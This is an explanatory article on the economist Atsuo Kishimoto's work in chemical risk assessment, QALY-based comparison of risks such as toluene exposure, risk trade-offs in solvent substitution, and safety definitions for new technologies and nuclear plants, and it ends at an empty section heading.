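# Atsuo Kishimoto on risk assessment, risk trade-offs and new technologies

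## Kishimoto's training in Japanese chemical risk assessment

Atsuo Kishimoto (born 1970) is a Japanese economist and risk researcher at Osaka University. He studies the questions governments and companies face when a chemical or new technology may harm people: how large the harm is likely to be, who bears it, and how much is worth spending to prevent it. He received his doctorate in economics from Kyoto University in 1998. According to the Tokyo Foundation's *Atsuo Kishimoto*, he worked from 1998 to 2014 at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, on risk assessment and the economics of environmental, safety and health regulation. He then moved to the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy, and in 2017 to Osaka.

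In an interview with the ELSI Center (2021), Kishimoto said he first worked on chemicals and nanomaterials, took up radiation and natural disasters after the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and later turned to AI and information technology. At the time he was director of the centre, which Osaka University founded in 2020 to study the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that technologies raise. NII's *Kishimoto Atsuo*, his entry in the national researcher database, lists him in 2026 as a professor at both the ELSI Center and the university's D3 Center, the successor to the data science institute he joined in 2017. The ELSI Center's staff list names him as director of its Practice Research Division.

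He learned his trade in chemical risk assessment, among a group of researchers around the chemist Junko Nakanishi.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the capacity of a substance to do harm, regardless of how much contact people have with it. Exposure is how much of the substance people come into contact with. Risk assessment combines the two to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Masashi Gamo, a colleague of Nakanishi's at AIST, explained the procedure in a public lecture, *Measuring the Risks of Chemicals* (2010), using two termite poisons as examples.

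The hazard of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that pest controllers used under Japanese houses, is that it is toxic to the nerves. According to data from around 1990, people living in treated houses took in about 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and the workers who applied the insecticide about 3.5. To set an acceptable daily intake, toxicologists take the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which they saw no harm, and divide it by an uncertainty factor. If animals show no harm at 100 micrograms and the factor is 100, the acceptable daily intake is 1 microgram. The World Health Organization had set the intake for chlorpyrifos at 1.5. The hazard was the same for both groups, but residents received about a sixth of the limit and workers 2.4 times the limit.

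For carcinogens, assessors usually assume that no dose is free of risk and multiply the dose by a slope, the added lifetime probability of cancer per unit of intake. Chlordane gave residents of treated houses a lifetime cancer risk of 1.7 in 10,000, well above the usual benchmark of 1 in 100,000. Japan banned it in 1986, and chlorpyrifos replaced it.

When Gamo asked university students whether the ban was right, a surprising number could not decide. The risk from one poison was given as a probability of cancer and the risk from the other as a ratio to a limit, so one could not be subtracted from the other. The ban had also moved part of the risk from residents to workers. Nakanishi had been looking for a way to compare risks measured in different ways since the 1980s.

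### From exposing pollution to measuring it

Nakanishi (born 1938) came to the field by accident. She told Michio Murakami, who interviewed her for *What Is the Value of Water?* (2024), that she had trained in catalysis, found no job, and in 1967 taken an assistant's post at the University of Tokyo that turned out to be in sewage. Japan's industrial pollution was then at its worst. The government maintained that treating household and factory wastewater together would reduce pollutants to zero. In 1969 Nakanishi began a survey of the Ukima treatment plant, where operators knew the concentrations in the outflow but rarely measured heavy metals in the inflow or the sludge. She drew up a balance of the inflow, outflow and sludge, published it in 1971, and showed that the plant was failing to remove much of what the factories sent it.

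Nakanishi opposed the huge sewer systems that carried wastewater to the sea and left rivers dry. She wanted small plants that returned the water to the river. But towns downstream drank from the river, and around 1980 it became clear that chlorine, which waterworks add to kill germs, produces carcinogens in the water. If any carcinogen was unacceptable, the sewage had to go to the sea. Nakanishi spent about ten years looking for something to measure that would resolve this contradiction. In the United States she found experts arguing over whether a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or one in ten thousand was tolerable. They had not agreed, but they had an index that people could use to reach agreement. Until then she had not known how to tell the public that it would have to accept some risk. The Americans discussed only cancer, and she thought she could go further by comparing cancer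 with other illnesses.

Nakanishi pursued this at Yokohama National University from 1995. In her project report, *Principles for Managing Chemicals*, she proposed loss of life expectancy as a common scale for risks to people and probability of extinction as a common scale for risks to species. Her management principle was to prefer the measures with the lowest extra cost per unit of risk removed. The group applied this to 85 safety and environmental measures. Kishimoto was already taking part, as first author of a study of the cost of cutting dioxin emissions from waste incinerators.

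In 2001 AIST opened a Research Center for Chemical Risk Management with Nakanishi at its head. Its main work for the next six years was a project funded by NEDO, a government agency for industrial research, and shared with two other testing and evaluation bodies. AIST's *Risk Assessment of Chemical Substances and Development of Assessment Methods* (2007) is the project's final report. The partners started from the 435 substances whose releases Japanese companies must report, scored them by quantity and toxicity, and screened 150. The screening only separated substances that posed no problem from those that might, and Nakanishi warned against using the results to compare the size of risks. The centre then produced detailed assessments of 25 substances, and of five more that AIST paid for itself. The project's 25 made up 62.9 percent of the reported releases and transfers in 2003.

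A detailed assessment estimated how exposure varied across the whole population. Measurements were too sparse for that, so the researchers built models, including one that calculated concentrations in the air over all of Japan on a grid of five-kilometre squares. Outside experts reviewed each assessment under their own names, and the centre printed their comments in it. Nakanishi wanted to rule out two excuses: that data were lacking and that an estimate erred "on the safe side". She also acknowledged that the work covered consumption and disposal poorly, that the attempt to measure every effect on one scale had not yet succeeded, and that 25 substances in six years was too slow when several hundred needed attention. Kishimoto wrote the assessment of the solvent toluene and the project's guideline on socio-economic analysis, and contributed to the assessments of 1,4-dioxane and ozone.

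### Ranking by days of life lost

The clearest example of the centre's approach is a ranking by loss of life expectancy that Gamo published with Nakanishi and the economist Toshihiro Oka in 2003. To calculate this loss, researchers combine the spread of exposures in a population with a dose-response function, a curve giving the probability of an effect at each level of exposure. They convert the effects into higher death rates, then use an ordinary life table to compare the average lifespan with and without the pollutant. The result is an average over the whole population, so a loss of one day can mean that one person in 10,000 dies 27 years early and the others lose nothing. A cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to an average loss of about an hour.

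Gamo later added rough figures for smoking. A selection from his list:

| Source of risk | Average loss of life expectancy, in days |
|---|---|
| Smoking, all causes | over 1,000 |
| Passive smoking, heart disease | 120 |
| Diesel particles | 14 (upper estimate 58) |
| Radon | 9.9 |
| Formaldehyde | 4.1 |
| Dioxins | 1.3 |
| Cadmium | 0.87 |
| Toluene | 0.31 |
| Benzene | 0.16 |
| DDT and related compounds | 0.016 |

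Such a list is for setting priorities. Diesel particles shorten the average Japanese person's life about ten times as much as dioxins do. A policy of dealing with carcinogens first would put benzene, which causes cancer, ahead of toluene, which Gamo's group assessed for other effects, even though toluene ranks higher on the list. The figures are coarse, but they span a factor of more than 100,000, so an error of two or three times in one figure would not move a substance from the bottom of the list to the top.

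The termite poisons can be compared on the same scale. Chlordane shortened life expectancy by 1.7 days for residents of treated houses and 2.1 days for workers. Chlorpyrifos, which replaced it, looks worse, at 2.8 days for residents and 31 for workers. Japan banned chlorpyrifos in buildings in 2003. The chlorpyrifos estimates, however, rest on a long chain of inference from exposure to enzyme inhibition, symptoms, poorer general health and finally a higher death rate. Gamo also told his audience that choosing an index means choosing values, because counting deaths treats losing a month of life the same as losing forty years, while counting lost days gives less weight to older people.

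### What a year of life costs

Because a large risk may be expensive to reduce and a small one cheap, the ranking of risks has to be combined with costs. In a lecture, *Methods and Problems of Socio-Economic Analysis*, Kishimoto (2006) described two ways economists do this. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares measures by their cost per unit of effect. For example, a company that must cut its benzene emissions by 30 tonnes a year works out the cost per tonne at each of its outlets and begins with the cheapest. Cost-benefit analysis, unlike cost-effectiveness analysis, requires putting a price on health, and is used to judge whether each measure is worth taking at all. Western governments valued an avoided death at roughly 300 to 500 million yen, so a measure costing 600 million yen per death avoided would fail this test.

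Kishimoto thought cost-effectiveness analysis was the handier tool for chemicals, although textbooks treat it as second best, for cases where cost-benefit analysis cannot be done. The centre used it in many of its assessments. Past controls on 1,3-butadiene, a carcinogen in exhaust gases, had cost 190 to 270 million yen per cancer death avoided. For the solvent dichloromethane the figure was 550 billion yen, because industry was spending 714 million yen a year to prevent an estimated 0.0013 deaths. He concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere unless those controls brought other benefits.

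He also showed in the lecture why Nakanishi distrusted safe-side estimates. Suppose assessors double their best estimate of the risk from substance A and, because they know less about substance B, multiply its estimate by ten. Preventing a death then appears to cost 300 million yen for A and 100 million for B, so B comes first. On the best estimates, the costs are 600 million and one billion, so A should have come first. Safe-side estimates are suitable for setting a safety limit, but using them to compare risks directs money towards the least understood substances. Someone who wants more precaution might accept that result, but it should be a deliberate choice.

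### Accountability before efficiency

Two years earlier, Japan was preparing to introduce regulatory impact analysis, an advance estimate of all the effects a proposed rule would have. In *What Should Regulatory Impact Analysis Look Like?*, Kishimoto (2004) distinguished two purposes for it, efficiency and accountability. For efficiency, the ministry converts every effect into money and checks that benefits exceed costs, as in the United States. For accountability, it describes the effects as concretely as it can, so that the public and the people affected can see what they are getting and object. Kishimoto considered accountability the more important purpose for Japan.

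He gave four reasons. Efficiency, which economics is good at analysing, is only one of the values a society cares about, and real decisions depend more often on fairness. He also argued that officials should make the decision by weighing varied information, and that a table of effects is more informative to them than a net benefit in yen. He pointed to British road planning, which had moved from a benefit-cost ratio to a summary sheet listing noise, air quality, accidents, landscape and access.

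His third reason was that Japan was not ready to put a price on life. The only official value of a death was about 35 million yen, derived from insurance payments. Spread over the 20 years of life that a traffic victim loses on average, this gives 1.75 to 2.7 million yen per year. Kishimoto compared this with the cost of past Japanese measures to control chemicals. Emergency measures against dioxins at waste incinerators had cost 7.9 million yen per year of life gained, the permanent measures that followed 150 million, the reduction of benzene in petrol 230 million, and the abolition of mercury in caustic soda production 570 million. At the official value, none of the measures he listed would have been worth its cost. A higher value would justify some of them, but there were few Japanese studies to derive one from, and he feared that critics would accuse the government of pricing human lives.

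The last reason was practical. Budgets mostly move within one field, where cost-effectiveness analysis is enough to rank the options.

He argued this because he suspected that, if the law required a positive net benefit, ministry officials would produce one for decisions they had already made, in calculations that only a few specialists would examine. He proposed publishing the physical effects and a list of recommended unit values, so that citizens, companies and researchers could do their own calculations. He hoped that people who disagreed about a rule could then find out which number they disagreed about. This required better prediction of effects, and he considered prediction Japan's real weakness. Predicting how a speed limit affects casualties takes two or three steps. Predicting the effect of a filter on diesel engines requires tracing emissions into the air, from the air to people's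 lungs, and from there to disease.

### Yamada's criticism

Kosaku Yamada, a physicist who had just retired from Kyoto University, attacked the whole approach in *On Junko Nakanishi's Risk Theory* (2007). He respected her early work on pollution but argued that her risk theory, against her intention, ends up condoning the pollution she once exposed.

The argument starts with endocrine disruptors, synthetic substances that interfere with hormones. Nakanishi had published a magazine article titled "Much ado about endocrine disruptors" in 1998. Yamada cited later laboratory work in which PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, disturbed the development of connections between nerve cells. A child whose brain develops badly may live as long as anyone else, so a scale based on days of life lost would record almost none of the harm. The harm also falls on children while the benefit goes to the chemical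 industry, so weighing one against the other hides a question of rights. An assessment can include only effects that somebody has already studied, so mixtures, effects on the next generation and substances that act more strongly at low doses than at high ones count as zero. The estimate is therefore too low, and a regulator who waits for proof on each substance will act after the damage is done. Yamada did not reject risk assessment outright, but he wanted to add a precautionary principle and steadily reduce the total quantity of synthetic chemicals.

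Nakanishi had already conceded part of this. Her project report described loss of life expectancy as rather insensitive to mild effects and recommended looking at measures that include quality of life, as Kishimoto did in his toluene study. Yamada quoted her 2004 book, where she wrote that risk assessment has such problems but still has to be done, and that one should use a different index where the first does not fit. The AIST project also covered several suspected endocrine disruptors, including bisphenol A and the plasticiser DEHP, which it assessed for damage to the testes and to reproduction. In his 2004 paper, Kishimoto asks ministries to show who bears the costs and who receives the benefits, which partly meets Yamada's point about the unequal distribution of harm.

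Nakanishi's experience with drinking water is a fair reply to anyone who wants zero risk, because the chlorine that produces carcinogens also prevents infections. The case for precaution is harder to answer. Kishimoto added that regulators can act before they know a substance's toxicity, by cutting emissions where each tonne costs least to cut. But this doesn't tell them how far to cut, and Yamada's objection still holds for harms that nobody has looked for yet. A low place in a ranking is reassuring only to the extent that the assessors knew which harms to count, and Yamada's students had complained that one of Oka's assessments of dioxins counted only cancer.

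## Toluene and substitute chemicals: comparing risks on one scale

Kishimoto responded to safe-side estimates by designing an assessment backwards from the decision it has to inform. He tried this on toluene and explained his reasoning in *An Assessment Strategy for Comparing Different Types of Risk* (2008).

Kishimoto argued that the existing methods suit two purposes, setting limits and screening. Limits include large uncertainty factors to protect children and the most heavily exposed people, so most people exposed slightly above a limit suffer no harm. When regulators screen a long list of substances, they also assume high exposure, for example by using a concentration higher than 95 percent of the measurements. They can then drop any substance that still passes. But neither procedure can show whether a substitute is safer than the chemical it replaces, or whether money spent on controlling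 a chemical would do more good preventing accidents. As his 2006 lecture had shown, the degree of caution varies between substances, which distorts any comparison.

Kishimoto doubted that specialists would correct this without being asked. Each step of an assessment has become its own discipline, whose experts apply the methods they already have, and the officials who use the results can rarely check them. He wanted officials to tell the experts what kind of decision they had to make.

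To compare different risks, Kishimoto needed expected values and a unit that covers both death and illness. He took the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) from medicine. Each year of life has a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (normal health), so someone who lives for ten years at a weight of 0.9 loses one QALY. The QALY lies between ordinary life expectancy, which counts every year alive as 1 however ill the person is, and healthy life expectancy, which counts years of illness as 0.

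### The toluene calculation

Toluene is a solvent in oil-based paints, printing inks and adhesives. Japan's environment ministry also lists varnish and nail polish among the household products that contain it. Japanese companies reported releasing about 132,000 tons in fiscal 2001, nearly all of it into the air. Official estimates at first left out fuel evaporating from cars and the extra exhaust from cold engines. Kishimoto (2005), summarising the assessment in his centre's newsletter, put total emissions at 267,000 tons after adding his own estimates for these two sources. Such omissions matter because controls on one source do not reduce emissions from the others.

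Kishimoto next estimated the concentrations people breathe. Most measurements came from places where concentrations were likely to be high, such as new houses and the areas around factories. For outdoor air he used the centre's five-kilometre grid model, which gave an average of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre and a maximum of 67. For indoor air he used a freedom of information request to obtain one-day measurements from inside and outside 207 homes. He subtracted the outdoor concentration from the indoor one to find how much indoor sources added.

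One-day measurements exaggerate the differences between homes, because they also reflect whether somebody opened a window that day. Kishimoto wanted annual averages, so he subtracted the day-to-day variation within a home from the total variation. Nobody had measured the day-to-day variation, so he consulted experts and then assumed that indoor sources give off toluene at a constant rate and that ventilation ranges from 0.5 to 10 air changes an hour over the year. On these assumptions, indoor sources add about 16 micrograms in a typical home, and between 4 and 67 in two-thirds of homes. He multiplied the indoor contribution by 0.9 because people spend about 90 percent of the day indoors. He counted the outdoor concentration in full because outdoor air also enters houses.

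He estimated the effects from a study of workers in gravure printing plants, fitting a dose-response function to each of eight symptoms that became more common with exposure: rough skin, weakness in the arms and legs, poor hearing, difficulty concentrating, a dulled sense of smell, a dulled sense of taste, throat trouble and difficulty speaking. He then grouped symptoms into states of health and weighted each state with the Health Utilities Index, a medical scale that rates eight attributes such as hearing, emotion and pain. Weakness, poor hearing and difficulty concentrating together have a weight of 0.92. Adding a dulled sense of smell and throat trouble lowers it to 0.89, and adding difficulty speaking lowers it to 0.87.

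Putting the exposures into the curves gave a loss of 197 QALYs a year for the whole of Japan. The newsletter also gives the number of people affected, and the number above the government's indoor guideline of 260 micrograms:

| Source of exposure | People above the guideline | People with symptoms | QALYs lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor sources | 2,600,000 | 1,760 | 159 |
| Vehicles and smaller facilities | 100,000 | 308 | 28 |
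| Facilities emitting over 30 tons a year | 110,000 | 114 | 10 |
| Total | 2,810,000 | 2,182 | 197 |

The large facilities look slightly worse than the vehicles and smaller facilities when measured by the number of people exposed above the guideline, but they do about a third of the damage in QALYs. Millions of people are exposed above the guideline, while the calculation predicts symptoms in about 2,200.

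### What a cut would cost

Kishimoto then calculated the cost of cutting the reported emissions by a tenth, about 13,000 tons, with equipment that burns the solvent vapour. At 33,000 to 100,000 yen a ton, the cut would cost 430 million to 1.3 billion yen a year. It would gain about 1.6 QALYs, at 270 to 810 million yen each. (The English translation of the article misprints the 1.6 QALYs as a cost.) In the newsletter he judged this somewhat more expensive than earlier measures against chemicals, and noted that changing the production process or switching to another solvent is often cheaper.

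Indoor sources cause four-fifths of the loss, but Kishimoto's colleagues found that ventilating homes would cost far more per QALY than controlling factory emissions. They compared the two in AIST's *Detailed Risk Assessment Series 25: Xylene*, which applied his method to xylene, a similar solvent. Burning xylene and toluene vapours at factories cost 110 to 380 million yen per QALY. Installing round-the-clock ventilation in every Japanese home would gain far more health, 57 to 104 QALYs a year, but would cost 2 to 3.2 trillion yen a year, or over 30 billion yen per QALY. The assessors thought the method too uncertain to support precise figures, but they considered a difference of about a hundredfold large enough to support a conclusion.

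### How far the figure can be trusted

Kishimoto told the article's reviewers that he had wanted to carry the whole procedure through once, and that he had forced some steps to get a number. He had not calculated the number's uncertainty.

The weakest step is extrapolating from factory workers to people at home. The data on the printing workers extend to about 180 milligrams per cubic metre. In a government survey of 199 people, cited in AIST's handbook of exposure factors, the median personal exposure was 34 micrograms per cubic metre, about 5,000 times less, and the highest was 2.5 milligrams. Kishimoto's article doesn't give the formulas of his curves or show them at household concentrations. The xylene assessment gives some indication, because it reused the toluene curves after adjusting them for xylene's toxicity. It found nobody above its reference concentration of 200 micrograms, which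 by the conventional test meant there was no cause for concern. Yet the adjusted curves gave a loss of 85 QALYs a year, and a separate curve for loss of appetite brought the total to 133. So the curves still predict illness at concentrations about a thousand times below the top of the workers' range. Either some people fall ill below the reference concentration, or the method counts illness that does not exist.

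Another reason for doubt is that 197 QALYs a year, over a life of 80 years, comes to about one hour per person, while Gamo's ranking puts the average loss of life expectancy from toluene at 0.31 days, or more than seven hours. Kishimoto acknowledged in 2005 that he still had to work out how far QALYs and loss of life expectancy could be compared.

He also left out two of the main reasons people were worried about toluene. One was sick-house syndrome, the complaints people develop in newly built or renovated homes, for which no study had established a dose-response relationship. The other was that toluene helps form ozone and fine particles, which was why Japan had decided in 2004 to cut emissions of organic vapours by 30 percent. Kishimoto acknowledged that he had omitted both because he could not quantify them, and said this did not make them unimportant. But they still count as zero in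 the total, which is Yamada's complaint about risk theory in general.

The government has kept to the conventional method in its own assessment of toluene. In January 2022 the health, economy and environment ministries compared estimated and measured exposures with a hazard value and found no site where exposure exceeded it. The value for inhalation is 0.1 parts per million, or 383 micrograms per cubic metre, which Kaoru Inoue of the National Institute of Health Sciences later recommended for household products as well. This comparison shows whether toluene in the environment is a cause for concern, but not how much benefit a further cut would bring.

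### Nuclear accidents, bird flu and climate change

One reviewer, Akira Ono, asked whether the method could also handle bird flu, climate change or a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. Kishimoto replied that QALYs apply to almost any risk to human health, including nuclear accidents, as long as assessors use expected values throughout. He said the statistics on traffic accidents were already good enough. For risks that cross borders, he thought who suffers would matter more than the total harm. For climate change, how to add up QALYs lost by different generations was still an open question.

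The answer on nuclear accidents is right about health. But a small chance of catastrophe can have the same expected value as steady minor illness, and many people who accept the arithmetic would still not regard the two as equal. A total in QALYs also omits the loss of homes and land.

### Risk trade-offs

A risk trade-off occurs when reducing one risk creates or increases another, called the countervailing risk. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two American specialists in risk policy, gave the idea its standard treatment in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). The typical case is a drug with side effects. Masaya Ichimura (2008) of the Nagoya Institute of Technology, discussing their book in *A Critique of Risk Theory*, pointed out that this is also an easy case, because the illness and the side effect both affect the same patient's health. It is harder to weigh damage to the ozone layer against the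 warming caused by the gases that replaced CFCs. It is also hard to choose between treating a factory's waste on site, at serious risk to a hundred workers, and sending it away, at slight risk to ten thousand people living near a dump.

Chemical substitution routinely produces such trade-offs. Nakanishi observed in 2007 that companies often replaced substances on official lists with unlisted ones, and that nobody could tell whether this reduced the risk. There may simply be less data on the unlisted substance. In its 2009 overview of a follow-up project on trade-offs, NEDO warned that careless substitution could increase the original risk or create a different one that cancelled the gain.

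Kishimoto and five colleagues applied the idea to industrial cleaners in 2010. AIST's *Risk Trade-off Assessment Document* (2021) summarises the results in English. Many companies were giving up two chlorinated solvents, trichloroethylene and dichloromethane. For each solvent, the assessors compared switching to the hydrocarbon n-decane, switching to a water-based cleaner, and keeping the solvent but installing a recovery unit that cuts emissions by 65 percent. They assumed that every business in the Kanto region, around Tokyo, would act at the same time.

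The countervailing risk was ozone, which forms in the air from organic vapours. n-Decane forms less of it than trichloroethylene but more than dichloromethane. Replacing dichloromethane with n-decane would prevent 0.00075 cancer cases a year in Kanto and cause 0.36 deaths from ozone. To add these up, the assessors counted about ten years of life lost per cancer case and between three days and one year per ozone death.

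| Measure | Life-years saved per year (median) | Cost per life-year (median, yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Trichloroethylene replaced by n-decane | 0.17 | 3.3 billion |
| Trichloroethylene replaced by water-based cleaner | 0.23 | 31 billion |
| Recovery unit for trichloroethylene | 0.15 | 2.6 billion |
| Dichloromethane replaced by n-decane | −0.021 | not calculated |
| Dichloromethane replaced by water-based cleaner | 0.0075 | 810 billion |
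| Recovery unit for dichloromethane | 0.0049 | 190 billion |

Companies that switch from dichloromethane to n-decane may therefore be paying to make people's health slightly worse. The assessors did calculate the uncertainty this time, and the result for that switch ranges from a loss of 0.28 life-years to a gain of 0.005. Over 90 percent of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much life is lost per ozone death. All the amounts are tiny because the outdoor risk from both solvents was already low. Even the cheapest measure costs about three times as much per year of life as the upper estimate for toluene. The calculation covers people breathing outdoor air, not the workers who handle the cleaners.

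Ozone determined the outcome for dichloromethane, but Kishimoto had left it out of his calculation for toluene. His estimate of 1.6 QALYs gained from cutting toluene is therefore probably too low, and the cost per QALY too high.

### Substitutes with little data

The toluene method requires a study of people who have fallen ill, but most substitutes have only scattered animal tests. In 2016 Gamo and the mathematician Jun-ichi Takeshita at AIST published a method that can use those tests. It compares each new substance with a reference substance whose effects on people are known, vinyl chloride for the liver and cadmium for the kidneys. They estimate the new substance's relative toxicity from animal tests and shift the reference substance's human dose-response function by that ratio. Where a test is missing, a statistical model estimates the result from patterns among about 165 other substances.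 When they removed known results and had the model predict them, 97 percent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual results.

They demonstrated the method on decaBDE, a flame retardant in plastics that manufacturers had partly replaced with a phosphate compound, BDP, which contained a little triphenyl phosphate as an impurity. They expressed exposure to all three chemicals as the equivalent amount of decaBDE. For effects on the liver, exposure without the substitution was 0.33 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. With the substitution, it was 0.29 using the best estimate of the new chemicals' toxicity and 0.63 using the upper limit, so they could not tell which option was safer. The estimated loss of life was negligible either way, at less than 10⁻⁵⁰ days, compared with 0.04 days for the usual benchmark for cancer risk.

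No observation could confirm a figure like that. It follows from the curve Gamo and Takeshita chose for the liver, which is so steep that it falls to practically zero at low doses, unlike the curves for toluene and xylene. Two substances can therefore differ greatly in QALYs because their assessors chose different curves, and someone who sees only the totals can't tell why. Kishimoto found much the same fault in safe-side estimates.

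### Ichimura's objections

Ichimura agreed that nobody should adopt a measure that does more harm than good, but he objected to how people use risk analysis in practice. Someone who wants action only has to point to a danger, so the analysis comes mostly from opponents of a measure, and he thought its usual errors favoured them.

One of these errors is listing countervailing risks arbitrarily. A chapter of *Risk versus Risk* on restricting older drivers' licences includes depression, falls while walking, crime on public transport and higher prices at local shops. Nobody can prove that any of these risks is zero, so an analyst can set a list of any length against a single risk. Kishimoto's method largely meets this objection because assessors have to estimate the size of each risk. The assessors who compared cleaning agents considered damage to the liver and kidneys, found it negligible and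 dropped it. Ichimura conceded that a single scale, such as Nakanishi's, keeps the list from growing without limit. The scale does not determine which effects assessors examine, as the different treatment of ozone shows.

He also argued that analysts exaggerate costs by taking today's technology as given. A control that nobody has had to buy yet has no market price, and the company causing the pollution may be the only one able to supply it. Competition lowers the price only after the government has decided to act. Ichimura quoted Nakanishi's admission that an industry could block a rule if its companies all insisted that it was impossible or too expensive. Kishimoto's method answers this objection only in part. It lists the cost per ton separately, so a critic can substitute a lower figure and see what changes, but Kishimoto's own figures come from existing equipment, and he did not estimate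 how far prices might fall.

Ichimura's third objection is that people break rules. In 1988 Britain banned feed made from cattle remains for cattle but still allowed it for pigs and poultry, which do not catch mad cow disease. In theory the permitted use carried no risk, but the feed got mixed up, and the disease continued until Britain banned such feed for all farm animals in 1996. An expected value can include the chance that people break a rule, as accident statistics do, but the assessors who studied the cleaners assumed that every recovery unit would perform as planned. Large uncertainty factors leave some margin for carelessness, even if nobody intended them to, so an assessor who replaces them with expected values has to allow for carelessness deliberately.

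The method helps least when experts are dishonest. In 1959 the chemical company Chisso's hospital fed factory wastewater to a cat, which developed Minamata disease, the mercury poisoning that was crippling people in nearby fishing villages. The company concealed the result, and the government did not recognise the cause until 1968. Publishing data and having outsiders review an assessment, as Nakanishi's centre did, makes errors easier to find, but reviewers can't check an experiment they don't know about. Ichimura concluded that the public's distrust of experts was often reasonable. He wanted to keep risk analysis as one tool with limited uses, and to design rules that would prevent serious harm even when some people broke them.

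## A cleaning robot and the question of how safe is safe enough

Toluene was already in use when Kishimoto assessed it, so he could draw on a study of printing workers who had developed symptoms. A new product has no such record. In the University of Tokyo interview *Qualtifying Safety and Security with Risk Concept*, he gave the example of a cleaning robot. A Japanese firm had developed the technology early but delayed the launch because it could not guarantee complete safety. Its staff discussed at length what would happen if the robot bumped into the family altar and knocked over the candles, or fell down the stairs onto a baby. The firm eventually shelved the product. Kishimoto called this the "what do we do if something happens" syndrome.

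He had read the story on the Sankei Shimbun newspaper's website two years earlier, and he did not name the firm. It may have been Matsushita, now Panasonic. RetailWire's *Matsushita Develops Cleaning Robot* (2002) describes a prototype with 50 sensors that the company hoped to sell within a few years. Tan (2015) reports in *Panasonic RULO Robotic Vacuum Cleaner* that Panasonic planned to release a robot cleaner in March 2015. But neither report connects the company with the altar.

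The firm had some reason to worry. In September 2025 Japan's economy ministry published a report of a serious accident involving a recalled robot cleaner, and suspected that the product was the cause. But the firm wanted a guarantee, which an estimate of how rarely robots hit altars could not provide.

Kishimoto has long used a slide showing how such projects stall. In his *Overview of the ELSI Center and Its History So Far* (2023), managers ask what the ministries think and what competitors are doing, send staff to find out about an international safety review, and suspend research until everything is clear. In his *Dealing with ELSI as a Social Technology* (2025), a manager also asks whether the project resembles one that recently caused a public outcry. Kishimoto wrote in a staff profile that he had seen many such cases while at AIST. Some developers had to stop work because they could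 not convince their management or quality assurance department.

He blamed the way Japanese people think about safety. They treat it as an outcome, so a product is safe if it has caused no harm. That view caused few problems as long as society treated unknown things as safe. A century ago people adopted cars even though they expected them to kill many people every year, and governments considered rules only after accidents. Attitudes began to change in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 2000s society treated unknown things as dangerous and wanted proof of safety in advance, which a new product could not provide because it had not yet been used.

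### The definition of safety

Kishimoto preferred the definition of safety in Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who write safety standards. The 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", while the previous edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk". Kishimoto and Hirai (2015), in *On the Change of the Definition of "Safety" in the ISO/IEC Guide 51*, concluded that the meaning was the same because a footnote treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Under either wording, a safe product can still hurt someone. Nobody can prove that a robot will never start a fire, but Kishimoto thought a firm could show that the robot poses no unacceptable risk.

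The firm estimates the risk, and then somebody decides how much risk is tolerable, considering the benefits, the costs, trade-offs with other risks, fairness and ethics. At a 2016 workshop on nuclear law, Kishimoto added that people must first decide what they want to protect. Once the tolerable level is set, the firm has to keep the risk below it, prepare for accidents with insurance and compensation, and present its evidence in a way the public can follow.

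For the robot, the estimate would cover how many homes have lit candles within its reach, how often it would hit them, and how often a fire would follow. Household trials and fire statistics could put rough limits on these numbers. To decide what risk is tolerable, one might compare the result with the injuries people suffer while vacuuming and consider what the robot is worth to someone who can no longer bend down.

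In the same talk, Kishimoto named three myths about safety he thought were widespread in Japan: that science alone can determine whether something is safe, that a good record proves it is safe, and that regulators guarantee safety. He answered that safety is a convention based on social agreement, that it is a process, and that whoever claims something is safe has to show that it is.

### What the Fukushima accident changed

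Kishimoto tested these answers on court rulings about nuclear reactors. After the 2011 accident, residents near several plants asked courts to stop the reactors from operating. The Fukui District Court ruled for the residents in 2014 and 2015, as did the Otsu District Court in 2016. The residents lost in Kagoshima in 2015 and again on appeal in 2016.

The Kagoshima judges required the power company to show that the new safety standards, and the finding that its plant met them, were not unreasonable. Once it had done so, the residents had to prove a concrete danger. The judges also accepted that a plant meeting the official safety goal had a negligible risk of a serious accident. The Otsu court also left the final burden of proof on the residents, but it held that a permit from the regulator did not by itself show that the company had examined the dangers properly.

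The Fukui court went furthest, holding in 2014 that even a remote chance of a concrete danger was enough. The residents in that case pointed to five earthquakes that had been stronger than the plants were designed to withstand. The company replied that such an earthquake was hardly conceivable at its own site, and that the five cases proved nothing about that site.

Kishimoto concluded that the accident had in practice shifted the burden of proof to the power companies, although the legal rule had not changed. He suggested that the companies, rather than the residents, were claiming zero risk. The companies now had to give concrete reasons to think their plants were safe, and he saw no way to do that except risk assessment, however uncertain the figures. This reading fits Fukui and Otsu better than Kagoshima, where meeting the official standards was still enough.

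Accidents also need a different calculation from pollution. Kishimoto wrote the risk from pollution as R = f(1, E, H), where the 1 means that exposure is certain, E is exposure and H is the hazard. For accidents he wrote R = f(P, S), where P is the probability of the accident and S is the severity of the damage. In a 2020 talk, he said that the 2011 disaster had combined a tsunami with nuclear plants, petrochemical complexes and a society dependent on cars, in many cases for the first time. People could not have learned the risk of these combinations from a record of past tsunamis.

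### Comparing risks across time and space

Kishimoto (2013), in *Redefining safety in the era of risk trade-off and sustainability*, argued that risk comparison had become too narrow. Familiar risks had fallen, reducing them further was expensive, and measures against them had created new risks. People had also begun to worry about less certain dangers, such as disasters caused by climate change and the side effects of new technologies. He wanted a common framework for comparing both kinds of risk, and thought existing assessments dealt poorly with substances, fields, risks, benefits, time and space.

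His example was geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight into space. This would reduce the risk from warming but might increase other risks to health and safety. An assessment confined to one substance or one country would miss much of the effect. The people who benefit may live on a different continent from those who are harmed, or be born fifty years later. In 2008, Kishimoto had left open the question of how to add up QALYs across generations.

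### Trans-science and the policy vacuum

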